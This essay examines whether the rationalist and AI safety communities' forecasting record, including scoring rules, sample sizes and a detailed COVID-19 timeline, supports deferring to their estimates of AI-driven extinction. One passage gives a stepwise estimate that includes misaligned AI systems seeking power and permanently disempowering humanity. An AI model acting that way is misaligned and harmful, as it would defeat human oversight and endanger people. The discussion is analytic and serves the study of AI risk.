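# The forecasting record of the rationalist and AI safety communities as a test of how well they reason

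## The argument from track record and what a fair test requires

Since the 2000s, writers in the overlapping rationalist and AI safety communities have published predictions about artificial intelligence and many other subjects, and readers can now check many of them. Defenders cite the successes as a reason to take seriously a much larger claim from the same communities, that advanced AI may kill or permanently disempower humanity, while critics cite the failures as a reason to discount it. Both sides use the accuracy of a person's past forecasts to judge how much weight to give that person's untested ones.

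### The two communities and the claim at stake

The rationalist community formed around LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning that Eliezer Yudkowsky launched in February 2009. He had been writing since 2006 on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and his essays from those years, the Sequences, became the forum's common reading. In them he teaches readers to hold beliefs as probabilities, to use Bayes' theorem to update those probabilities on new evidence, and to watch for cognitive biases. Because the community organises itself around forming accurate beliefs, outsiders have some reason to check whether its beliefs are accurate.

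Yudkowsky had already founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to speed up the development of AI. He then came to think that AI systems might become more capable than people and dangerous to them, and by 2005 the institute was focusing on that danger. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Some of its money has come from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to that movement, recommended about $2.1 million for MIRI in 2019 and another $7.7 million in 2020.

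The AI safety community is the wider set of researchers, forecasters and funders who work to reduce harm from advanced AI. It includes MIRI, but also academics in machine learning and staff of AI companies, many of whom would not call themselves rationalists. The overlap with effective altruism is also partial. In LessWrong's 2016 survey, about 22% of respondents described themselves as effective altruists. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that the active effective altruists surveyed generally rated AI risk as a less promising cause than some others.

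Nobody keeps a membership list for these communities. *2022 Survey Results*, a write-up of one LessWrong survey, lists 166 responses in 2009, 3,083 in 2016 and 61 in 2020. *ACX Survey Results 2025* drew on 5,975 readers of Astral Codex Ten, the other main gathering place. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*, by the organiser of LessWrong's unofficial census, treats the readers of either site as a reasonable approximation of the community. That is probably fine for a demographic chart, but the approximation matters more for a track record, because a good forecast by an AI safety researcher who never read the Sequences is poor evidence that the Sequences work.

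The claim being tested is a probability. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of the field, asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent human disempowerment was before 2100. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports a median of 25% and a mean of 34% among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, with individual answers from 5% to 95%. The question did not mention AI, and at least one respondent had nuclear war in mind, so the figures are not purely an estimate of AI risk. The organisers note that people who work on such risks have mostly concluded already that the risks are serious. One commenter guessed that the invited circle represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject. MIRI's leaders are well above the median. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, its president, titled their 2025 book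 *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Some people estimate the probability by breaking the claim into steps. The forecaster Eli Lifland, whose estimate appears on LessWrong's *Forecasting & Prediction* page, used six, each conditional on the ones before it: that people can build advanced AI with planning ability and strategic awareness by 2100 (80%), that they will have strong incentives to use it (85%), that aligning it will be hard (75%), that misaligned systems will seek power and do enormous damage (90%), that this will permanently disempower humanity (80%), and that the result will count as an existential catastrophe (95%). Multiplying these probabilities gives about 35%. No one has a set of past cases against which to check the individual probabilities, so people look at the forecasters' track records instead.

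### The argument and its mirror image

Spelled out, the defenders' argument has four premises:

1. Members of these communities made predictions that other people can check.
2. Their predictions did better than those of a comparison group.
3. The difference came from how they reason.
4. The same reasoning produces their catastrophe claims and is reliable there too.

The conclusion is that outsiders should defer to the communities to some degree, moving their own credence in catastrophe towards the communities' even if they cannot judge the technical arguments. The argument relies on all four premises, and a reader who is 80% confident of each one, given those before it, should be only about 41% confident that all four are true.

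The critics' version keeps the form of the argument but changes the second premise. Critics argue that the communities made checkable predictions, that these did worse than other people's, that the cause was a fault in how the communities reason (such as overconfidence or listening too much to one another), and that the same fault affects their beliefs about catastrophe. A small example from within the communities appears in the LessWrong discussion of *Why were we wrong about China and AI*. One participant believed that members had wrongly expected the Chinese Communist Party to be frightened of AI, but was less concerned about that error than about other users' defensiveness afterwards, which the participant read as a hint of "epistemic rot". Judging a whole community's habits of thought from one failed prediction requires the same support as judging it brilliant from one success.

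A more modest criticism, which people easily confuse with the mirror image, is that nobody has shown the communities to be better than anyone else. If this is right, the defenders' argument fails and readers lose one reason to defer to the communities, but their credence in the catastrophe claim should still rest on the direct arguments. To justify a lower credence, a critic has to show that the communities' record is worse than the alternatives, which takes as much work as showing that it is better.

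The causal premise tends to get the least attention. A December 2012 post on LessWrong's *Surveys* page has the title "Participation in the LW Community Associated with Less Bias", and an association of that sort fits two stories. Perhaps the community makes people less biased. Or perhaps people who were already careful, well educated and fond of probability puzzles like to spend time there. On the second story the members might forecast well without the community's methods deserving any credit. (Resisting a textbook bias on a questionnaire is also some distance from forecasting well.)

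On the last premise, the community's own reference entry on forecasting, on LessWrong, says only that a good record warrants more confidence in later predictions "in the same area". Defenders therefore need to show that predictions about the fate of humanity under advanced AI are in the same area as predictions about a pandemic or a benchmark score.

### How to score a forecast

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim. Someone whose credence in a claim is 25% should regard a £1 bet on it as fair if winning would bring a £3 profit.

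Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and what happens. If a calibrated forecaster calls 40 things 70% likely, about 28 of them happen. Calibration is valuable, and most people lack it, usually because they are overconfident. But a forecaster can achieve it without any skill at telling which events are more likely than others. In a city where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

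The Brier score rewards forecasts that are both calibrated and informative. It is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that does not counts as 0, so lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, hence the common rule that an average above 0.25 is worse than guessing. The Brier score is also what statisticians call a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 70% and says so has an expected score of 0.21, but if she exaggerates to 90%, it rises to 0.25.

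The logarithmic score is also proper. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2. An 80% forecast receives a penalty of 0.32 bits if the event happens and 2.32 bits if it doesn't. The two rules treat extreme confidence differently. Under the Brier rule, the penalty for a failed 99% forecast is 0.98, not much more than the 0.81 for a failed 90% forecast. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalties are 6.64 and 3.32 bits, and the penalty for a failed 100% forecast is infinite. The choice of rule therefore matters when scoring a group whose critics accuse it chiefly of overconfidence.

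Bits can also be used to compare forecasters, which matters more for this subject. The difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores measures how strongly the outcome favours one over the other, with each bit representing a factor of two. Suppose Ann says 80%, Ben says 40%, and the event happens. Ann gave it twice the probability that Ben did, so the outcome favours her by one bit. A reader who had thought their two sets of probabilities equally likely to be the right ones should now put odds of 2 to 1 on Ann's. If the event had not happened, the outcome would have favoured Ben by 1.58 bits, because he gave that result 60% and Ann gave it 20%, a factor of three. A reader can add up the bits from independent questions.

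### What makes a test fair

A tally of this kind is informative only if the predictions came before the outcomes, a clear rule decides who was right, and the tally includes every prediction. It must also compare the forecasters with a suitable group and cover enough independent questions.

"AI will soon transform the economy" has no clear rule for judging whether it came true, since its author could claim success after almost any decade. "A named system will score 90% on a named test by the end of next year" does have one. Many interesting predictions fall between these two. The participant who complained about the China forecast also granted that China's readiness to pause AI is not entirely knowable. If nobody can settle that question, the forecast can't be counted as an error.

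The State of AI Report (2026), an annual industry review, publishes predictions and later grades them, which is good practice but still leaves room for interpretation. By July 2026 its editors had graded 59 predictions from the 2018 to 2024 editions as 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses. The hit rate is 53% if partial hits count for nothing, 59% if they count for half and 66% if they count in full. The editors grade their own predictions and advise readers to be suspicious of the partial hits. They also warn against comparing the result with a coin flip, because most of the predictions concern unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition, and someone who predicted that nothing unusual would happen would have scored well. A hit rate alone doesn't show how confident the forecaster was in each prediction.

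A fair test has to account for how many people were making predictions. The 2016 LessWrong survey had 3,083 respondents. If each of them had answered the same ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about three would have got all ten right and about three would have got all ten wrong. An admirer could cite the first group as proof of extraordinary foresight, and a critic could cite the second as proof of poor judgment. In a large community that writes down many opinions, someone will have predicted almost any outcome. Whoever runs the test should therefore decide beforehand whose predictions count: one named person's, an average of the members', or those of writers the members already treated as authorities. LessWrong users have disagreed since at least 2022 about who can claim a track record at all.

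A fair test must also specify whom rationalists are supposed to forecast better than. The best-studied case is that of "superforecasters", generalists with a proven record in forecasting tournaments. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Yagudin and Arb, 2022) separates three claims about them: that they beat the public, that they beat simple statistical models, and that they beat experts. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others, and the interest in superforecasting comes mostly from the claim about experts. Similarly, forecasting better than the average newspaper reader would be some achievement for rationalists, but it would give no reason to prefer them to a specialist.

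The right comparison group depends on the purpose of the comparison. Testing whether rationalist methods improve forecasts requires people who resemble rationalists in everything except the methods. LessWrong's users mostly have degrees and work in computing, engineering or the sciences, so the natural control group is other engineers. A reader deciding whom to believe needs to compare rationalists with whoever she would otherwise listen to. *On comparison of expert* (2017), a theoretical paper on testing forecasters, points out that a person who rejects an expert still has expectations. She relies instead on another expert or her own intuition, which may never have been tested. The paper therefore proposes testing forecasters against one another rather than individually.

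For a fair comparison, forecasters also need to answer the same questions at the same time, since anyone who forecasts later knows more. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Warren Hatch of Good Judgment objects on these grounds to recent claims that AI systems have nearly caught up with the best humans. He points out that the human baseline on the one leaderboard that compares the two is two years old, and that the AI models now face completely different questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 avoided this problem by asking superforecasters and domain experts the same questions over the same months. Most arguments about the rationalist record lack a common set of questions like this.

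### How many questions it takes

Even a test that meets all the other conditions may be too short, and the length required is surprising. Take a list of events each of which has a true chance of 60%. One forecaster knows this and always says 60%. Another always says 50%. When an event happens, the better forecaster gains log₂(0.6/0.5), about 0.263 bits, on the other. When it does not, she loses log₂(0.5/0.4), about 0.322 bits. Her average gain per question is

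0.6 × 0.263 − 0.4 × 0.322 ≈ 0.029 bits.

A reader needs log₂(20), or 4.32, bits of evidence to reach odds of 20 to 1 in her favour. Dividing that by the bits each question provides gives about 149 independent questions.

The average run reaches 20 to 1 after 149 questions, but luck moves the total a long way in both directions. At that point about half of all runs will still be short of 20 to 1, and in roughly one run in eight the forecaster who says 50% to everything will be level or ahead.

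A simulation supports the same conclusion. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* (2023), by an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus who writes as nikos, compared a perfect forecaster, who always states the true probability, with others whose probabilities included random noise. A forecaster who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat the perfect one in about 24% of 50-question contests. With 100 questions, which is a lot for a tournament, a standard significance test detected even a fairly large difference in skill less than half the time.

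A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* drew a different conclusion, that if 100 questions cannot separate two forecasters, perhaps the difference between them is small and does not matter much. The commenter added that even the top 20 entrants in a recent Metaculus contest differed by more than that. This seems fair, but it weakens the argument from track record for both sides, because a difference in reasoning too small to show in 100 questions is also too small to change anyone's credence in extinction much. Public commentators seldom answer close to 100 questions. One contributor to the discussion of *Improvement for pundit prediction comparisons* thought it extremely unlikely that pundits would ever answer enough questions to be told apart, unless some of them were terrible.

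Requiring the forecasts to be independent makes a fair test harder to achieve. Someone who expects AI to advance quickly will predict high scores on ten different tests, and if AI does advance quickly, most of those predictions will come true together. As a rough correction, when *n* results all have a correlation of *r* with one another, their average is about as informative as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent results. Ten questions with a correlation of 0.5 are then worth fewer than two independent ones. A long list of correct forecasts about AI progress may therefore amount to a single correct forecast that progress would be fast.

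The test needs fewer questions when the forecasters disagree more. The table gives the average evidence per question and the number of independent questions needed to reach odds of 20 to 1, if the first forecaster's probability is the true one.

| First forecaster says | Second forecaster says | Average bits per question | Questions for 20 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 50% | 0.029 | 149 |
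| 70% | 50% | 0.119 | 37 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.278 | 16 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.531 | 9 |
| 90% | 10% | 2.536 | 2 |

A few famous predictions can be strong evidence about which side forecasts better if one side said 90% and the other 10%, but they are weak evidence if both would have given similar probabilities. The same applies to warnings of unlikely events. Suppose one person gives a disaster a 10% chance and another gives it 1%. If it happens, the evidence favours the first person by 10 to 1, or 3.3 bits. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the second by only 1.1 to 1, or 0.14 bits. One correct warning therefore outweighs about two dozen false alarms, provided the person who gave the warnings said 10% each time. If they had said 90%, a single false alarm would favour the sceptic by 3.3 bits.

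All of this assumes that the forecasters wrote down probabilities. If a writer said only that something was likely, or that the experts were not worried enough, a later reader has to supply probabilities for both the writer and the experts, and a friendly reader and a hostile one can score the same sentence very differently.

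## Did the rationalist community see COVID-19 coming early?

Some rationalists cite COVID-19 as evidence that their methods work, because the community "called it early". That phrase can mean that members forecast a pandemic, that they raised the alarm before other people did, or that they gave good advice. One of these claims can be true without the others. Someone might have given a pandemic a 10% chance in January and bought a month's worth of rice without telling anyone. She would have acted sensibly, but she would not have predicted the pandemic or warned anyone.

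The best-known statement of the claim is *Seeing the Smoke*, which Jacob Falkovich published on his blog Putanumonit during the outbreak in 2020. He compared the public to people who stay seated in a room filling with smoke because nobody else has got up. He called reacting to smoke a learnable skill, gave "credit to Rationality for teaching it", and offered his post as an exam answer "for reality to grade".

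### What people wrote, and when

The oldest LessWrong post with the forum's COVID-19 tag is *Rationalist prepper thread*, from 28 January 2020. Its author suggested staying at home, wearing a mask, goggles and gloves, storing a month of food and water, and taking vitamins and light therapy for the immune system. The author was undecided about the size of the threat. Chinese case counts were doubling every two days, a rate that would have made the whole world ill in March, but the official figures missed many mild cases, so the disease might be less deadly than it looked. The commenters disagreed too. One already kept about a week of supplies and saw no need for more, and another told people with no plans to visit China that "the appropriate course of action is to do nothing".

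The forum then went fairly quiet. *Has LessWrong been a good early alarm bell for the pandemic?*, a LessWrong member's audit from 3 April 2020, counted six relevant posts up to 20 February, including one about washing hands and one about lasting disability among survivors. The rate rose to about one a day over the following week, and to four or five a day after 27 February.

On 25 February somebody asked *At what point should CFAR stop holding workshops*, referring to the Center for Applied Rationality, a Bay Area organisation that teaches the community's methods. The top answer relied on guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and inferred that CFAR should cancel once officials had confirmed spread inside the country and begun announcing measures such as school closures. Another person saw "very little danger for now". Falkovich published his post two days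 later. It appeared on LessWrong on 28 February as *Seeing the Smoke* (Falkovich, 2020), and the site's moderators added it to their curated selection.

Many other people were worried by then. In a Morning Consult poll of 24–26 January, 37% of Americans were very concerned about the virus spreading in the United States. On 2 February The New York Times reported that many leading infectious disease experts thought a pandemic was likely. On 25 February the CDC told Americans to prepare for severe disruption, and San Francisco declared a state of emergency.

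| 2020 | Rationalists and effective altruists | Everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24–28 January | Matthew Barnett's warning on the Effective Altruism Forum (26th); first tagged LessWrong post (28th) | US poll on concern (24th–26th); Imperial College London estimates that each case infects 2.6 others (25th) |
| 30 January – 3 February | A post by the blogger Siderea (30th); an 80,000 Hours podcast (3rd) | World Health Organization (WHO) declares a global emergency (30th); New York Times article (2nd) |
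| 5–14 February | LessWrong posts on hygiene, disability and forecasting | Santa Clara County declares a health emergency (10th) |
| 17–24 February | Falkovich sells a tenth of his shares (17th) | Italy begins local lockdowns (from the 21st); first sharp fall in the S&P 500 (24th) |
| 25–28 February | Workshop thread (25th); *Seeing the Smoke* (27th and 28th) | CDC warning and San Francisco emergency (25th); Canada's health minister advises people to stockpile (26th) |
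| 29 February – 6 March | Bay Area effective altruists postpone events (about the 4th) | Shoppers empty supermarkets; California declares an emergency (4th) |
| 11–13 March | LessWrong posts about school closures (13th) | WHO declares a pandemic (11th); US national emergency (13th) |

The argument depends on differences of a few days, so small errors in dating matter. The April audit placed the prepper thread on 20 January. A commenter corrected this to the 28th, which must be right, because people in the thread were already quoting case counts for the 27th. The audit also dated the stock market crash from 20 February and concluded that LessWrong had lagged the market by about a week. Another commenter pointed out that the S&P 500 stayed within its recent range until the 24th, which cuts the lag to three days.

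### Forecasts with numbers attached

The few probabilities and estimates that survive from those weeks don't show that rationalists expected a pandemic before the evidence for one was clear.

One of the commenters on the prepper thread took the median forecast on Metaculus, about 311,000 infections, and multiplied it by ten to allow for the chance of something much worse. The commenter then estimated the risk of dying personally:

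(3 × 10⁶ ÷ 8 × 10⁹) × 1/100 × 4 × 1/5 × 2 ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁶

The bracket is the share of the world's population infected, and 1/100 is the chance that an infected person dies. The other factors adjust for living in a dense city, being young and having a weak immune system. The result, six in a million, seemed too small to worry about. This is a reasonable way to estimate a personal risk, and the commenter was open about inventing several of the numbers. But confirmed cases passed 311,000 before the end of March, 3 million by early May and 80 million by the end of the year.

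Barnett's post of 26 January is better evidence of foresight. He thought it reasonable to put the chance of a global disaster, which he defined as over 50 million deaths within a year, at more than 2%. The reported toll after a year was far below that, but a 2% forecast loses only 0.03 bits on a logarithmic score when the event doesn't happen, and the post was still valuable as a warning.

Rationalists also held a prediction tournament in mid-January 2020. A participant later recalled that only one entrant had thought the virus more likely than not to kill 10,000 people, a total it reached in March. Low odds were defensible at the time, since China did not confirm that the virus spread between people until 20 January.

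By the end of February the forecast probabilities were higher but still not very high. A commenter under Falkovich's LessWrong post reported that Metaculus gave a 19% chance of the virus spreading to billions of people. The CDC had already said that wider spread within the United States was a matter of when, but that is a much weaker claim and is compatible with the Metaculus forecast. Another commenter was over 90% confident that readers would encounter the virus within a year or two. That was a good forecast, but the same commenter wrongly predicted that the panic would be bad for a few months and then blow over.

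A community member who covered the outbreak for Vox remembers the prevailing view around the start of February: the virus was a big deal but would more likely than not be contained. If, for illustration, that meant a 30% chance of a pandemic, the rationalists' forecast scores 1.6 bits better than that of a complacent columnist who would have said 10%. It scores 1.2 bits worse than the forecast of the experts in the New York Times article, if "likely" meant 70%.

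### The case that the community was not early

In December 2025, Yarrow Bouchard compared LessWrong's posts with events elsewhere on the same dates and concluded that the community's early warning about COVID-19 was a myth. Some North American shops had sold out of face masks in January, before LessWrong's first post tagged as being about the virus. The forum's writers did not sound very worried until the last days of February. Its most prominent warning, *Seeing the Smoke*, came three days after the CDC and San Francisco issued theirs on 25 February, and two days after Canada's health minister advised people to store food and medicine.

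According to Bouchard, the forum's members became alarmed at about the same time as everyone else, or possibly a few days later. Bouchard argues that nobody has produced good evidence that they were ahead, but does not claim to have shown that they were clearly behind.

That narrower conclusion holds up well, though the comparison is a little unfair to LessWrong. Bouchard compares the earliest warnings from anywhere outside LessWrong with the most prominent post on that one website. It was also hard to pick out the important reports at the time. A LessWrong member who later reviewed Falkovich's post counted 85 New York Times articles on the virus in the first week of February and thought that two of them had mattered. The same reviewer thought the post was roughly in line with the paper's coverage in the week it came out. The poll has weaknesses too. Its respondents also expressed a good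 deal of concern about Ebola and Zika, and people can easily tell a pollster that they are very concerned without having changed any plans.

The best replies to Bouchard cite dated documents. Barnett's post, Siderea's post and the 80,000 Hours podcast all appeared by 3 February, and Bouchard's search of LessWrong would have missed them because they were published elsewhere. A community member's Vox article of 6 February quoted a source who urged officials and reporters to stop deriding people's fears and pay attention to the high likelihood that things would get worse. Late January discussion threads on Slate Star Codex, the predecessor of Astral Codex Ten, typically had 10 to 20 comments on the virus, some of them debating the odds of more than 500,000 deaths. These documents show that some people in the wider community were taking the virus seriously in January, but not that a larger share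 of the community than of the public was doing so.

Private records are weaker evidence than public documents but stronger than memory. In one household's chat log for 6 February, the residents discuss what they would run out of if they had to stay indoors for weeks. Most of the remaining evidence is memory. One member recalls being certain, weeks before friends and colleagues in Massachusetts were, that life was about to change. Another had heard that some rationalists chose in advance whom they wanted to be locked down with. Falkovich wrote on his blog, Putanumonit, that "Rationalist Twitter" was discussing supply chains by the middle of January, but he wrote this six weeks later. People who worried early are more likely to remember and mention their reaction than people who dismissed the threat.

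Private preparation, even if common, counts against the claim that the community raised the alarm. A commenter on the April audit had prepared early but explained that "you won't see any warnings from me on LessWrong or Facebook", because anyone else could draw the same conclusions from public information. The member who wrote the audit thought this was a mistake, and that people who understood the danger had been too quiet to help the rest.

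Other defenders argued instead that rationalists were unusually willing to act on a small chance of something terrible, whether or not they were the first to mention it. Their main example is Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor who bet that the market would fall and made about 700%. Bouchard replied that people post about the options trades that go well. This objection is hard to answer because there is no list of everybody's trades.

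Dominic Cummings, who was chief adviser to the British prime minister in 2020, later credited rationalist writing, including *Seeing the Smoke*, with persuading him that the country's policy had to change. His account is the strongest testimony in the community's favour, and it suggests that the argument was not obvious to everyone at the top of the British government. But it is better evidence that the community was influential than that it was early. A commenter compared it with Kim Kardashian persuading Donald Trump to grant clemency to Alice Marie Johnson, which showed that she could influence him but not that she understood criminal justice well. Bouchard also doubts the sequence of events. In mid-March, 229 scientists were still publicly urging the government to adopt stricter measures, and it did not announce a national lockdown until 23 March.

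### Earlier than whom?

The community was not ahead of infectious disease experts as a group. On Windows on Theory, a computer science blog, Boaz Barak compared the tweets of a research institute at Imperial College London with those of Robin Hanson between 1 January and 14 February 2020. The institute was tweeting about the virus before 20 January, but Barak found no tweets about it from Hanson in that period. In February Hanson correctly said that the virus would spread widely, but Barak found nothing in his tweets up to the 13th that a reader could not have learned from the experts. On the 14th Hanson proposed deliberately infecting volunteers under controlled conditions. Barak looked at only one institution and one contrarian, and admitted he was too lazy to look at more, so his comparison is more an illustration than a survey.

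Other dated examples support this. In an article of 24 February, Mark Olshaker and Michael Osterholm, who directs CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, wrote that the virus spread through the air like influenza and that people could pass it on before they had symptoms (quoted in CIDRAP, 2020). Nineteen days later, a well-received LessWrong post argued for transmission before symptoms. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Coronavirus news* (2020) lists interviews that the school's experts gave in January and February, including one with the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch on 28 February titled "The Coronavirus Isn't Going Away".

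Experts did not all agree. One member of the community with contacts in public health later wrote that he had followed the prevailing view among experts too closely, and that the epidemiologists in his Twitter feed had been even slower than he was to recognise the disaster in March.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had sympathised with the rationalists for years, and his change of mind shows how the experts' early warnings came to be overlooked. On 4 February he told a friend who had asked about the virus that ordinary flu was a much greater risk. On 30 March he apologised to her in *On “armchair epidemiology”* and wrote that he should have told her to listen to contrarians, rationalists and technology investors. His list included Yudkowsky and Hanson, but also Bill Gates and Nicholas Christakis, a physician and sociologist. In the comments he agreed that many epidemiologists and virologists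 had been "extremely right extremely early", and said that they had mostly lacked power at the CDC and the WHO. David Karger, a commenter, asked how many of the unconventional voices had been wrong. Aaronson answered that those who had been wrong should lose credibility, but he didn't say how many there were.

Whether the community was ahead of governments depends on the government and the decision. The CDC and San Francisco warned the public before LessWrong's main warning. But *All Bay Area EA events will be postponed until further notice* dates from about 4 March, before two local counties advised people to cancel non-essential public events. An emergency department worker in Australia wrote under the April audit that LessWrong had been two or three days ahead of hospital management. These leads were real but short, and they may be weak evidence of forecasting skill, because an official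 has to consider whether a warning will cause panic or shortages, while a private person who cancels a party doesn't.

The stock market is a harder benchmark to beat. LessWrong as a forum was a few days behind it, though a few individuals were ahead. The clearest case is Falkovich, who sold on 17 February, but only after Yudkowsky asked how markets ought to react to an obvious looming pandemic. Falkovich recalled that most people who answered agreed that investors should be panicking, but then trusted the markets over their own judgment. The member who did the April audit later reinterpreted the crash after finding that 21 February was the first day on which at least three countries outside China each reported ten or more new cases. In his revised view, investors were waiting for confirmed spread in several countries and sold once they saw it. Share prices are also a poor measure of how many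 people will fall ill. The S&P 500 had regained its February level by August 2020, in the middle of the pandemic.

Rationalists probably did take the virus more seriously in February than the average member of the public. Most rationalists defend this version of the claim when pressed, but it has the least data behind it because nobody polled LessWrong users. In late January, 37% of Americans called themselves very concerned, so a poll of LessWrong users at that time would have had to find a higher share to support the claim.

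Several similarly educated people outside the community, the natural control group for its methods, acted about as early. In MIT Technology Review's *How to prepare for the coronavirus*, the journalist Antonio Regalado describes hauling protective suits, sterile gloves and bags of potatoes into his Boston house a month earlier. He asked his Twitter followers about "pandemic shopping" on 28 January, the date of LessWrong's prepper thread. Scientific American reported that physicists called off a meeting of 11,000 people on 29 February, 36 hours before it was due to start and some four days before the Bay Area effective altruists postponed their own events. The data scientists Howard and Thomas (2020) were later than Falkovich, publishing their call for people to avoid crowds, *Covid-19, your community, and you*, on 9 March.

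Some other educated people were slower. A commenter on Aaronson's blog had suggested in mid-February that the physicists cancel their meeting, and the head of department accused him in front of the faculty of fear-mongering. When Aaronson himself raised the alarm on 12 March in *First it came for Wuhan* (2020), one reader still hoped that his picture was "at least somewhat worse than reality". The evidence on both sides is anecdotal, and it doesn't show that people who had read the Sequences were clearly ahead.

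Even if rationalists were clearly ahead of others in seeing COVID-19 coming, that would not show why. A reader of the blog Putanumonit doubted that rationality training had contributed much, since the mathematics was simple, and suggested that the community had instead given its members other people to dissent with. In Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity, a single ally was enough to make many people stop going along with a wrong majority. If this explanation is right, any group of friends willing to look odd together would have done as well.

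### Was the advice any good?

Most of the early advice was sensible and modest. Falkovich had stocked a month of necessities, which he thought would cost about $100, and put off booking flights for April. In *Coronavirus*, posted on Slate Star Codex on 2 March 2020, Scott Alexander told readers that food mattered most and that they probably didn't need to store water or buy a generator, because Wuhan had kept its water and electricity. He also asked them not to let his post overrule advice from government agencies. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who was not part of the community, gave much the same advice in Scientific American's *Preparing for Coronavirus to Strike the U.S.* and described preparation as an altruistic act.

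Tufekci had also warned about Ebola in 2014, citing a CDC projection of a million cases. The eventual total was about 30,000. Alexander did not count this as a failed prediction, since she had said only that the epidemic might be terrible and that people should prepare. He was right, but by the same standard, a rationalist's warning in 2020 does not quite count as a successful forecast, even though it turned out to be necessary.

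Early advice on masks is the community's strongest example. The prepper thread recommended them in January, while the CDC did not advise the general public to cover their faces until early April. The Australian hospital worker said that Slate Star Codex had recommended widespread use a week before the local health authority. Rationalists were not alone, though. Shoppers had been buying masks since January, Tufekci was arguing for them in the mainstream press, and a Czech campaign independent of LessWrong got most of the country wearing home-made ones within about a week.

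Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher with a background in medicine and public health, made the harshest criticism from inside effective altruism. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2020, he granted that many effective altruists had recognised the danger well before most non-experts. But he said that their discussion since then had been a "miasma of obnoxious stupidity", and that other people with relevant training were thinking of leaving. He said amateurs were proudly rediscovering things that any epidemiology textbook covers, such as right-censoring (people infected last week have not yet had time to die, so dividing deaths by cases underestimates the fatality rate) and imperfect ascertainment (mild cases go uncounted, so the same calculation overestimates it).

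The comments under Falkovich's original post contain both. He defended a fatality rate of 2%, arguing that deaths lag infections by two to four weeks, and a reader answered that uncounted cases must bring the rate down. The reader cited the cruise ship Diamond Princess, where 6 of 706 infected people had died, and expected few further deaths. A later comment put the toll at ten. Lewis's point was that they could have started with the conclusions they eventually reached. Falkovich was also careless with a simpler figure, writing that Chinese cases had grown by 60% a day to reach 17,000 on 2 February. Going by the count of 830 on 23 January quoted in the prepper thread, growth was about 35% a day, and at 60% the total would have been around 91,000.

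Lewis was especially annoyed by confident attacks on the British government for trying to slow the epidemic instead of suppressing it. He had read the papers of the government's scientific advisory group and thought they were weeks ahead of anything effective altruists were saying. Even if the critics turned out to be right about policy, he said, it would be by luck.

Lewis also criticised the advice to wear cloth masks. In a randomised trial among healthcare workers, those given cloth masks had done worse than the control group. He acknowledged the usual objection that many people in the control group wore medical masks, so the trial could not show whether cloth masks were harmful or medical masks were protective. But he wanted people to read the trial before recommending cloth masks. He believed that the virus spread mostly by contact, and later research pointed to airborne transmission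 instead, but his complaint about method doesn't depend on how the virus spreads.

The community's most widely praised contribution, the microCOVID calculator, came later and was good science communication rather than a forecast. It converts activities such as an indoor dinner or a walk with a friend into units of a one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus, so that users can keep to a weekly limit. A LessWrong member led the project, but most of the contributors were not rationalists. They began it in May 2020 for their own use and released a public version on 29 August. One effective altruist used it to convince his father that meeting people outdoors was safe. An infectious disease doctor described it as a clear and friendly version of tools the medical profession already had, and the research company Mathematica had released a similar calculator in May.

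The same liking for caution and calculation caused problems in 2021. Jan Kulveit, who had worked on a pandemic forecasting project with other LessWrong members, thought the community had been right early about masks and that its overreactions in February 2020, such as quarantining parcels, were reasonable given what people knew. But members were slow to relax as estimates of the fatality rate and knowledge of airborne spread improved. Some avoided fairly safe outdoor activities even after full vaccination, which was inconsistent with the risks they accepted in the rest of their lives. Kulveit also described what he called inverse gullibility. After health agencies made some bad mistakes in 2020, some members dismissed everything those agencies published, including the US Food and Drug Administration's research summaries, which he thought were often good.

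## Early expectations about how AI would be built

Yudkowsky began writing about advanced AI in the late 1990s, so his early predictions concern the subject he knew best, whereas rationalists wrote about COVID-19 as amateurs. Some of his predictions were also plans, because they concerned technology he hoped to build himself.

### Predictions from 1999 to 2005

When he was about 20, Yudkowsky (1999) explained in *The Plan to Singularity* how a small movement might bring about the Singularity, by which he meant the creation of an intelligence greater than any human's. He was in a hurry because he expected nanotechnological weapons to destroy the world if nobody intervened. Working from experts' guesses, he had first put a 50% chance on nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) arriving by 2012 and a 95% chance on its arriving between 2002 and 2020. After some laboratory breakthroughs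 and large investments, he moved the date for the 50% chance to 2010 or earlier.

His account of how this would happen changed quickly, though he expected disaster both times. In January 1999, Brown (1999), a member of the same mailing list, quoted him as naming "grey goo", runaway machines that consume everything, among the most probable causes of death. In his November message *Re: NANO: Custom molecules (gulp!)* (1999), Yudkowsky was no longer worried about grey goo, because he thought any competent designer could avoid it, and instead feared a war fought with nanotechnology.

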